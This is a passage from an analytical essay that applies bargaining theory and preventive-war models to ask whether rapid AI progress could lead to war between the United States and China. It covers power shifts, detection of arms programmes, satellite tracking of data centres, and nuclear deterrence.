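| 10 years | 99.4% |

A government that cared 95% as much about next year as about this year would attack if the shift took one year, but not if it took five or ten. Very few governments plan as if the world ten years from now mattered almost as much as today, and one facing an election certainly does not. In this model, fast change is more dangerous because the loss comes soon enough for ordinary leaders to care about it.

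If AI advances as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse project, and armed forces adopt it just as quickly, a power shift that used to take ten years might take one.

### Which side is gaining, and from where

The condition is the same whether state 1 is the leader or the laggard. Powell makes this explicit in his 2004 version, where bargaining must fail if the expected shift in either side's power is larger than the surplus. The direction of the shift determines only which state attacks, because the state losing power is the one with a motive to do so.

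But a state's chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so the size of a possible shift depends on where the state starts. A state with a 0.9 chance of winning can gain at most 0.1. With d = 0.2, that gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is less than the required 0.2, so the trailing state has no reason to attack over the leader's further progress. If a laggard jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the result is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is enough for the leader to attack. In general, state 1 can gain at most 1 − p, so no shift is large enough to give its rival a reason to attack once d exceeds (1 − p)/(2 − p).

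| Rising state's chance of winning today | Largest possible gain | No shift suffices once war destroys more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |

So if two states start with even odds of winning, no shift in power is large enough to lead to war when the war would destroy more than a third of the value at stake. A nuclear war would presumably destroy far more, so the argument depends heavily on whether the states expect a war to stay conventional.

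On these numbers, a fast shift in power can lead to war whichever side gains, but the danger is much greater when a state is catching up than when one with a commanding lead pulls further ahead. A state with only a modest lead could still trigger an attack. At d = 0.2, this applies to any state whose chance of winning is below 0.75, if that chance suddenly rose to 1.

The table is also based on the assumption most favorable to peace, that after the shift the weaker state keeps everything the two save by avoiding war. Powell notes that a state with more bargaining power keeps more of this surplus, which cushions it against a loss of strength. If the two split the savings evenly instead, patient states fight once Δ(1 − d) exceeds d/2. With d = 0.2, the shift needed for war falls from 0.25 to 0.125. A shift from even odds can then lead to war as long as fighting destroys less than half the value,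 up from a third. A rise from 0.9 to 1 still doesn't lead to war, but only narrowly (0.08 against 0.1). If the stronger state could dictate all the terms, any shift would be enough. A dominant state might well be able to do that, so its final gain in power may be less safe than the table suggests.

A leader's progress can also make war less destructive as well as make its victory more certain, which the simple formula misses because it holds d fixed. Suppose a leader would win with probability 0.9, but war would destroy half the value at stake. The trailing state can expect only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from fighting, so it normally doesn't attack. Now suppose a breakthrough will soon let the leader win for certain and destroy only 2% of the value. The leader could then take 0.98 by force, and the trailing state could count on no more than 0.02. It expects more than that from fighting now, so it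 attacks. This is what a decisive strategic advantage would mean in the model, and it is the main exception to the rule that a commanding leader's gains are safe.

### Leads that come and go

Patell and Guest suggest that rivals might worry less if they expected an American advantage to be temporary, since Washington would then have to keep its promises only until they caught up. That is reasonable if rivals are worried about how long a promise has to last. In Powell's model, however, a temporary lead creates a second motive for war, because the leader now expects to decline. If its chance of winning is 0.8 now and will fall back to 0.5, the shift against it is 0.3, and with d = 0.2 it attacks before its advantage disappears.

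This may be the model's best support for the claim that the danger persists when the leader changes. Leads in AI tend to be short, so each country could in turn have one to lose. But a lead would have to last long enough to be useful in a war. Powell cites an average length of about 15 months for the 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985. The average American lead in AI models is seven months, so it could be gone before an average war was half over.

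### When neither side pulls ahead

If both states improve at the same rate, p does not change and the condition is not met. Powell shows that the condition can never hold in an unchanging setting. So the claim that rapid progress makes war more likely even when neither side gains on the other needs a different argument.

Part of that support could come from expectations. Suppose two equal states are equally likely to make the breakthrough, which would raise the successful state's odds from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected shift is zero, so neither has reason to attack yet, however much is at stake. Once it becomes clear which of them will succeed, the expected shift is 0.4, and the other attacks if d is 0.2. The danger lasts from when leaders can see which state will succeed until that state can use its new power. Very fast progress might make that interval too short to prepare an attack.

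Doubt also reduces the motive to attack. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, and whether the United States is on course to get one. If a rival at even odds gave each of these a 70% chance, it would put the chance of both at 49% and the expected shift at 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245. With d = 0.2 that gives 0.196, just below what an attack requires. Patell and Guest add a third doubt, whether Washington would want to use such an advantage to threaten its rivals' survival. If the rival put that at 70% as well, the result would fall to about 0.14. In a case this close, modest reassurance or a frightening intelligence report could affect whether the rival attacks.

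A large first-strike advantage has much the same effect as a power shift, even when neither side is gaining on the other. If state 1 attacks first, it wins with probability p + f, but if it waits and its rival attacks, it wins with probability p − f. A state that keeps negotiating therefore risks losing the advantage to its rival. Powell shows that bargaining between patient states fails when 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. If d = 0.2 and p = 0.5, bargaining fails when striking first gives a state more than a 62.5% chance of winning. New weapons could create such an advantage for both sides at once.

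Fearon doubts that striking first is often worth so much. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of workable settlements, which makes other problems more likely to end in war. The 1914 example is less reassuring when technology changes rapidly, because leaders facing a weapon that is a few months old have not lived in peace with it for years.

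Powell argues that an even contest can also end in war because staying even costs too much. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that he feared the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one state prefers war when the two sides together spend a larger share of their resources on arms each year than a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of those resources (d = 0.2), they would have to spend more than a fifth on arms every year, or somewhat less if attacking also brought an advantage. Few rivals have spent that much in peacetime, so an AI race would have to become extraordinarily expensive before its cost alone gave either side a reason for war.

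### What the model leaves out

In the model, power shifts for reasons that nobody controls. Powell calls the causes a "black box" and asks for more work on them. In a technology race, the causes are largely government decisions about how much to spend, what to export and how fast to go. A rising state that expected an attack could slow down or give away part of its advantage. Fearon notes that European states once did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A laggard has the same choice, so the numbers above apply to the case where nobody adjusts.

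Another assumption of the model is that the winner of a war takes everything and the loser never recovers. An attack on an AI programme might destroy some data centres and delay the rival by a year, after which the same shift would begin again with a much angrier opponent. Fighting would then be worth less to the declining state than it is in the formula, so war would be less likely.

The worst outcome in the model is to end up with nothing, and it counts the same whether a state loses a war or gives in peacefully. Most governments would consider the destruction of their cities worse than a humiliating settlement, so a trailing state with little chance of winning may choose not to fight even when it expects to lose almost everything in bargaining. This weakens the example in which a desperate state attacks for a 0.05 share.

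Each country in the model is also a single decision-maker. Powell relaxes this assumption in a separate example, in which a ruling faction starts a war because victory would help it stay in power, even if the balance between the two countries is not shifting. Suppose the faction keeps 80% of the state's resources while it rules and 20% if it loses office, and has an even chance of staying in office if it settles. If each country is equally likely to win the war and d = 0.2, the faction prefers to fight if victory would raise its chance of staying in office above about 92%. That is a high threshold, but a government that had tied its reputation to winning a technology race might come closer to it than most.

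No one can say with any confidence what p or d would be in a war between the United States and China, or what either government believes they are. Powell admits that plausible values are extremely hard to find for models this simple. Such models are more useful for showing which changes would matter than for predicting a war. Fearon is similarly careful about the historical record. He thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growth in 1914 made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

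## What changes when rivals cannot see each other's progress

In Powell's model, power shifts on its own, and the declining state can only accept the change or attack. In practice, governments cause most sudden shifts by building weapons, which a rival can try to stop. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, measured shifts with a standard index of national power, which averages a state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, energy use, iron and steel output, troops and military spending. Between 1816 and 2007, the balance between two major powers at peace moved by more than 10% in a single year only three times on the full index, but 111 times on troops and military spending alone.

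Part of that contrast arises because the index averages six numbers. If the other four stood still, the two military components would have to move by about 30% to shift the index by 10%. Troops and spending are also only a rough guide to who would win a war. Still, populations and steel industries take decades to grow, while a government can double its military budget within a year or two, so most sudden shifts probably come from the military components.

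An arms programme takes time to produce usable weapons, so a rival can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready. If the threat is believable, a state considering such a programme expects to lose its investment and does better not to start. Debs and Monteiro show that peace prevails when both sides can see the decision to arm, even if the resulting shift in power would have been large. In the model in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011), fully informed states never fight because of a shift in power if they can bargain over the sources of that power. A rising state can reassure its rival by giving up some of its future strength, for example by accepting a demilitarised zone or cancelling a weapon. For Debs and Monteiro, war becomes possible again when a state may be able to arm in secret.

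### How likely detection has to be

In their model a "target" decides whether to arm, and a "deterrer" decides whether to attack it. If the deterrer discovers the programme, it attacks before the weapons are ready. The symbols are:

- p_s is the chance that the deterrer discovers the programme in time.
- w_T(0) and w_T(1) are what the target could expect to get by fighting without the new weapons and with them.
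- δ is the weight on the next period, as in Powell's model.
- k is the cost of the programme.

The target benefits only if it escapes detection, which happens with probability 1 − p_s. It therefore has no reason to arm as long as:

(1 − p_s)δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ k

Suppose the gain, after discounting, is 0.4 of the value at stake and the programme costs 0.1. Peace then requires (1 − p_s) × 0.4 to be no more than 0.1, where p_s is the chance that the deterrer detects the programme, so that chance must be at least 75%. If the deterrer would detect only half of such programmes, the target expects to gain 0.2 for a cost of 0.1, which gives it a reason to arm secretly and reveal the weapon once it is finished. The formula includes no loss from an attack beyond the wasted investment, so a lower chance of detection would deter a government that also feared for its cities.

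Faster technology makes the condition harder to meet, because it leaves less time for detection. A deterrer with a 50% chance each year of discovering a programme has a 75% chance of discovering one that takes two years, which is just enough to deter the target in this example. If AI shortened the programme to one year, the chance would fall to 50% and the target would arm. To deter it, the deterrer would then need a 75% chance of discovering the programme within that year.

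A deterrer may attack even when its spies have found no weapons programme. Suppose it would lose 0.4 if the target armed successfully and 0.1 by attacking now. It should then attack if it puts the chance of a hidden programme above 25%. Say it starts with a 50% estimate, and its spies had a 50% chance of detecting a programme if one existed. When they find nothing, its estimate falls only to a third, so it attacks, and two out of three such attacks hit a state that was not arming. If the spies had a 90% chance of detecting a programme, the estimate would fall to 9% and the deterrer would hold back.

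Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. A state that expects small losses from attacking needs less evidence that its rival is arming. If the losses from an attack were only 0.02 in the example above, a suspicion of just over 5% would be enough.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq. American officials had some reason to distrust a report that Iraq had no weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had found a nuclear weapons programme much larger than outsiders had suspected, and no inspectors were in the country between 1998 and late 2002. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made Iraqi weapons seem potentially more harmful, since Iraq might pass them to terrorists. Washington also expected a short, cheap war. In October 2002 President George W.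 Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud.

The United States invaded the following March. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, so the invasion was a preventive war against a programme that no longer existed. The group also found that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have forbidden weapons. Being fully open with the United States would have shown Iran that he was weak. A government developing AI could face the same difficulty if it has several rivals and wants to reassure only one of them.

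The last months before the invasion fit the model less well. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by early March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The political scientist David Lake argues in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) that both governments deluded themselves and failed to update their beliefs. If Lake is right, better information might not have prevented the war, and openness about AI might do little to persuade a government that has already decided what its rival is doing.

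### When uncertainty keeps the peace

Some kinds of uncertainty make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a 2017 paper by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, drops the usual assumption that states know a power shift is coming. In its model, states have to estimate future shifts from past and present strength. States still sometimes fight over these shifts, but less often than models with perfect foresight predict. Bas and Schub find support for this in data on wars between states.

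This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro, because the two papers study different kinds of uncertainty. A state has less reason to fear waiting if it doesn't know how far power will shift, but if it can't tell whether its rival is arming, it can no longer use threats to deter the rival from starting. Governments face both kinds of uncertainty about AI, and I know of no estimate of which effect would be larger.

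There is also evidence that foreseeable shifts in power can be dangerous. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), by Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson, built a statistical forecast of states' future strength. The higher a state's expected future chance of winning a war, the more likely another state was to start one against it. If threats always deterred visible shifts, forecastable gains would not have this effect. One possible explanation is that many of the gains came from economic growth, which a government can't easily cancel to please a rival.

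Governments want AI for their armed forces, while companies build it to sell. This mix makes AI development harder to deter than a bomb programme. Suppose the programme in the earlier example also brought commercial benefits worth 0.4, which the target would lose if the deterrer attacked. The total gain would rise to 0.8, and peace would require an 87.5% chance of detection instead of 75%. If sales covered the cost before any attack, k would be zero and only certain detection would keep the peace. These calculations also assume that the threat of attack is believable, which is much less obvious when the target has nuclear weapons.

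### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

Data centres are the easiest part of a rival's AI effort to see. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers recognise them in satellite images, mainly from outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. They estimate a site's power from the type, number and size of the cooling units, then work out roughly how many chips that power could run. At a Google site in Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, and calculated a cooling capacity almost identical to the figure in a permit document.

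The estimates are usually less exact than that. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With that margin, its estimate of 170 megawatts for Huawei's Horinger site implies a range of about 120 to 240 megawatts. On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Smaller sites are easy to miss, and some designs have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Governments with their own satellites and spies presumably do better.

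New data centres also give rivals some warning. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for construction but slow enough for a rival to notice. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using satellite images of these sites to help check future AI agreements.

It is harder to tell who is using the chips. AI companies rent much of their computing power, often under secret terms, so a data centre in Malaysia might be working for a Chinese developer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the chips available to China are equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Rented capacity abroad accounts for about a million of the total and is the largest source of uncertainty.

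Smuggling is the other big unknown. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese models would need, came to about the same total, 2.8 million. That agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

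### What stays hidden

Counting chips is only a partial guide to a rival's progress, because two developers with the same chips can be at very different stages. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites cannot show which algorithms a data centre is running or what the resulting models can do. Governments have exploited such ignorance before. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same military aircraft past a parade more than once so that foreign observers would overestimate how many it had.

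Anthropic's recent progress shows how much an observer can miss by counting chips. METR found that the pace of this progress had doubled, but faster growth in training compute did not cause the doubling, so someone who tracked only Anthropic's data centres would have had no reason to suspect it.

Tests of public models would have revealed more, but with a delay. Infobae reports that the technical document for Anthropic's released model Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included unreleased models. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and found that the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

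Even close observers had underestimated the pace. thezvi notes that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. A foreign intelligence service might estimate the pace more accurately if it had a source inside the company, or much less accurately if it didn't.

A government may not even know what its rival has learned from it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, by the engineer Eric Drexler, cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had been inside some American infrastructure systems for years before its presence became public in 2023. If China had stolen an important AI method just as quietly, Washington might believe it had a lead that no longer existed.

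Because so much is hidden, leaders may act on beliefs that are badly wrong, as Washington did over Iraq.

### Whether fast progress can also be visible

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for getting quickly through the ambiguous period before AGI. Her argument depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress, though not each other's code. Kreps also suggests that governments and companies build separate AI systems for simulating crises and agree on common ways to test them, which would let rivals compare forecasts without sharing the systems.

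Kreps acknowledges that disclosure is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer mutual openness, but each does better by hiding its own progress, whatever the other does. A state that discloses alone may end up at a disadvantage. China, for example, might decide that secrecy gave it an early advantage in modelling crises or deceiving its rivals. Kreps proposes small, verifiable steps, since even rivals have reason to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation. But small steps take time, and Kreps also wants the ambiguous period to be short.

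METR's work at Anthropic gives mixed evidence on whether a company can move fast and stay open. Anthropic invited outsiders to examine internal data and interview its staff even as it accelerated AI development. But in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check.

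The conflict between openness and secrecy probably gets worse as progress speeds up. The evidence that would best convince a rival of a developer's pace may also help the rival match it, and each secret is worth more when it brings faster progress. Publishing a single figure, as METR did, avoids giving away the method. But Beijing would then have to trust an American non-profit's judgement of an American company without seeing the evidence.

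Release delays also hide more when progress is fast. If a developer releases a model three months after finishing it, and progress has doubled in speed, outsiders are behind by six months' worth of progress at the old rate. To keep them as well informed as before, the developer would have to halve the delay. But it may have good reasons to lengthen it, such as using the model privately to build the next one or preventing rivals from copying it. Drexler adds that automating AI research makes sudden leaps more likely and the speed and direction of future progress more uncertain.

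Hardware gives Kreps's argument its best chance of holding up. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and outsiders have been able to follow this growth through satellite images and permits. The number of chips a developer has is currently a poor guide to how fast it is improving, but it might become a better one if AI systems come to do most AI research, since those systems need chips to run.

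Openness could also backfire. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that a country might become more worried once it learned how far ahead its rival was. In Debs and Monteiro's model this problem does not arise, because a state never starts a programme if it expects its rival to see it and attack. But AI programmes are already under way, and their developers expect to profit from them. If a country suddenly learned that its rival was about to pull far ahead, it could launch an attack that it would not have launched otherwise.

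Kreps is probably right that fast, visible progress would be safer than slow, hidden progress, at least in terms of miscalculation. But so far the speed-up has come from the parts of AI development that outsiders find hardest to see, and greater speed gives developers more reason to hide them. Brundage's objection that speed is dangerous in itself would still apply if all progress were visible.

### No peaceful settlement, or no time to find one

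*AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) distinguishes two ways that rapid, AI-driven progress could lead to all-out war. In "fundamental instability", no peaceful arrangement exists that every side has an interest in keeping. This could happen if one state was about to outmatch all the others and could not credibly promise to leave them any power. In "failure to navigate", a workable arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it.

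In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, and each has a 50% chance of winning a war that would cost it $20. Both do better than war with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each wrongly believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it will expect $60 from war and refuse anything less, so no split can satisfy both. Secret advances could produce this mistake, because each government would know about its own breakthroughs but not its rival's.

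Normally, a state that thinks its rival is underestimating it can demonstrate its strength. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt explains that this may not work with a secret technological advantage, because using a new weapon on a small scale would give the rival a chance to study it and respond. The state might therefore keep the weapon hidden until it could be decisive. Cotton-Barratt expects such private information to become more common and more valuable as technology changes faster.

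Leaders could also fail to find a settlement simply because it was complicated and unfamiliar. It might have to divide control over AI as well as the wealth AI produced, since many governments value power for its own sake. Each side might hold out for terms it considered fair, or refuse to give up any sovereignty. The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, to negotiate their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles. If technology were advancing ten times faster, talks of that length would span 25 years of progress at the old pace.

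In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the American government after the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was available, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought it gave an advantage to the first state to develop it wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Role-playing is weak evidence of how officials would react in a real crisis, but the exercises suggest that a disagreement over the definition of AGI could affect how much time a government gives diplomacy.

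Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is probably the easier danger to reduce, because governments can study the situation and work out possible agreements in advance. AI might eventually help too, by inspecting weapons without revealing other secrets or by acting as a trusted arbiter. But Cotton-Barratt expects the risk of war to rise before such tools are good enough and before rivals trust them.

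## Nuclear deterrence and attacks on AI programmes

By Powell's reasoning, a power shift should not lead to a nuclear war, because the war would destroy too much. Nuclear deterrence could still fail in two ways. One state might acquire the means to destroy or block the other's nuclear weapons, and stop fearing retaliation. Or a state might attack only its rival's AI programme, expecting that the rival would not use nuclear weapons in response to the loss of data centres.

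### What nuclear weapons do to the balance of power

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A state that has it can destroy an enemy's cities even after losing every battle. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI is very unlikely to take this ability away from a state that looks after its weapons properly, and that reaching AGI second would therefore be much less disastrous than many people fear.

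Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which neither the United States nor China could safely invade, even though its population is about 7% of America's and 2% of China's and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally to survive. By the same reasoning, the United States could not conquer China even if AI made the American economy ten times larger.

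Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can prevail in a nuclear crisis if it cares more about what is at stake. AI could make a state much stronger militarily without making it care more about Taiwan, so it should affect the outcome of a nuclear crisis less than the outcome of a conventional war.

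But nuclear weapons don't rule out every war over a power shift. Fearon thinks AI could help a state seize or defend territory that its opponent would not risk its own cities for, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If both governments expected such a war to stay conventional, a power shift could still give one of them a reason to fight.

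*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrents as well. Fearon doubts that subnuclear dominance would give a state much power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could answer any serious enough threat by raising the risk of nuclear war.

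### Finding and destroying a rival's weapons

A disarming strike has to be almost perfect. If a rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 13%. Even with a 99.9% chance against each weapon, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one survived. These figures assume that each weapon's survival is independent of the others', but in practice a single mistake, such as a misread sensor, could spare dozens at once.

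Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to destroy mainly because they are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent" and locate every mobile launcher on land. It would do this largely by combining readings from many different sensors into one picture, a technique called sensor fusion.

The RAND analyst Edward Geist examined this possibility in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises the argument, some sensor-fusion problems are too complex, and the available information too poor, for any computer to solve, even a quantum one. A defender can use decoys to make the problem as hard as it likes. If a state hides 100 real launchers among 900 convincing fakes, the attacker must either tell them apart or hit all 1,000. AI would also help the defender by making the fakes more convincing.

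Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern its hardest cases, and an attacker might need only an approximate answer. Finding 95% of the launchers would be very useful in most military operations. But a disarming strike that missed 5% of 200 weapons would leave ten, enough to destroy ten cities. Geist's argument therefore applies more strongly to disarming strikes than to the use of AI to find military targets in general.

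Defenders can also move their forces. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior, Russia in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of foreign submarine hunters. Defenders can also make their choices unpredictable. If a general chose between several plans by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence could not predict the choice before the order went out. Randomness protects only against prediction, so it would not help a submarine that the enemy could already see.

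Fearon thinks the most basic obstacle to a disarming strike is that nobody could test the whole plan. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work correctly the first time. Engineers can improve an air-traffic system by watching it operate every day, but a simulated nuclear strike is only as accurate as its assumptions about the enemy. An AI might estimate a 99% chance of success, and the government would have no good way to check.

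That should deter a careful leader. But a leader who had seen the same AI predict correctly for years, in areas where people could check its predictions, might find its estimate more persuasive than Fearon expects.

### Missile defence and command systems

A state could instead try to stop missiles after launch. Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. Attackers can use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or nuclear weapons that don't travel by missile. Russia has already done some of this for reasons other than AI. Its worries about American missile defence and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty appear to have contributed to its developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

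A third possibility is to break into the systems leaders use to control their nuclear weapons. Fearon proposes rigorously air-gapping these systems, which means keeping them physically separate from outside networks. Some orders still have to go by radio, but encryption combined with printed tables of random codes could protect them. A cyberattack on communications would also probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack, or overthrow the government, before the other side restored control.

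Fearon admits to having no answer if AI learned to brainwash or blackmail the people inside the system, or the country's leaders, but suspects that nuclear weapons would not be among the five worst problems in such a world. Fearon complains that the debate becomes pointless if people answer each countermeasure by imagining a still more capable AI. If AI could do anything that physics allows, no government could be trusted with it, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. It is more useful to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

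The complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle how likely the extreme cases are. Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" among the possible weapons, and a government might worry about those because it couldn't plan for them. But the named routes all seem to have plausible countermeasures. Delaney reaches a similar view in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Even an unusual method, such as using tiny drones to block missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

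### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

Fearon shows that a threatened state has many possible responses, but it is less clear that the state could put them in place quickly enough. Suppose AI let one state track its rival's submarines within a year, and the rival needed five years to build replacements or disperse its forces. The rival would be vulnerable for four years. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that stay as they are, and that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation.

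The attacker would also need time to build and deploy new sensors and missiles, and a rival could observe this happening. A new cyberattack could give much less warning, so a sudden improvement in AI seems most worrying as a threat to command systems, even though the effect might be brief.

A government can take some countermeasures within hours, such as putting bombers in the air or sending mobile launchers out of their bases. But those steps look like preparations for war, so a rival that had no plan to attack might begin to fear being attacked. Programming missiles in advance so that they need no contact after launch would protect them against electronic interference, but Fearon acknowledges that it would be dangerous. Efforts to restore deterrence could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if they worked.

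### How investment changes the balance between attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given current technology. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. In its models of ground invasions and software attacks, extra investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. For example, a small army defending a long border leaves gaps that an invader can use. If both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to close the gaps.

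A simplified version of the software case, in which a system has 100 flaws, shows why. The attacker finds each flaw with probability a, and the defender independently finds and fixes each one with probability b. The attacker can then use 100 × a × (1 − b) flaws on average.

| Chance that attacker finds a flaw | Chance that defender fixes it | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
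| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |

If AI improves both sides' searches equally, the danger rises and then falls. Fast progress would shorten the dangerous middle period, which fits Kreps's argument for getting through the transition quickly. In the last row, a state that is far ahead could use 81 flaws against its rival, which could use only one in return (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). In cyber conflict, a wide gap could therefore be more dangerous for the trailing state than any stage of a close race.

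Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders in ground war, because attackers must cross open ground and expose themselves. Cyber weapons might discourage war if both sides had them, since neither could be sure that its own equipment would work. But if only one side could disable the other's communications and protect its own, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

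In nuclear strategy, a better defence can make attacking first more attractive. A shield that stopped 20 missiles would be of little use to a country facing an arsenal of several hundred, but could be very useful if that country struck first and left its enemy with only 20. So an offence-defence balance that favoured missile defence would not make the nuclear rivalry safer.

### Fear of a disarming strike

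Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. If Beijing believed that American AI would soon be able to find all of China's nuclear weapons, Fearon's arguments would help little unless Beijing accepted them. Neither government can easily show its rival that such a capability does not exist.

But it would be odd to start a nuclear war because of this fear. China would have much safer options, such as building more weapons and hiding them better. While the United States still has a second-strike capability, China would be inviting immediate destruction to avoid possible weakness later. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely for similar reasons, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

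Fear of being disarmed is a more plausible motive for attacking the technology before it works. An attack on data centres would spare American cities and nuclear forces, so Chinese leaders might hope for a limited response. If they thought this was their last chance to avoid permanent inferiority, they might accept considerable risk. Mueller likens China, if it faced decisive defeat in the AI race, to the Japan of 1941, which was desperate enough to start a disastrous war.

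In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger says "self-induced fears" about AGI could make the rivalry unstable. Companies may add to these fears when they describe AGI as a decisive weapon. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military value, but notes that the American government has less influence over these beliefs than companies trying to attract investment have.

### Attacking only the AI programme

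Delaney lists ways a state might attack a rival's AI development, starting with cyberattacks on data centres and model training. More severe options include sabotage by hired criminals, the assassination of leading researchers, and conventional missile strikes. The most extreme are nuclear attacks, including a high-altitude explosion that would damage electronics across a continent. Governments already use cyberattacks routinely, so a state could attack an AI programme without appearing to start a war.

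Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war. A simple calculation shows how the most obvious considerations fit together:

- L is the loss the state expects if its rival succeeds, as a share of everything at stake.
- s is the chance that an attack would prevent that loss.
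- c is the direct cost of the attack, including limited retaliation.
- e is the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war.
- n is the loss from a nuclear war.

Attacking is worthwhile if sL is greater than c + en. Suppose the state expects to lose 0.4 of everything at stake (L), and an attack has a 50% chance of preventing this (s), so the benefit is 0.2. If the state would lose 0.02 directly from attacking (c) and 0.9 from a nuclear war (n), the attack is worthwhile as long as the chance of nuclear war (e) is below 20%. Most leaders would want much better odds, but the example shows how a limited attack could appeal to a government that would never choose a nuclear war.

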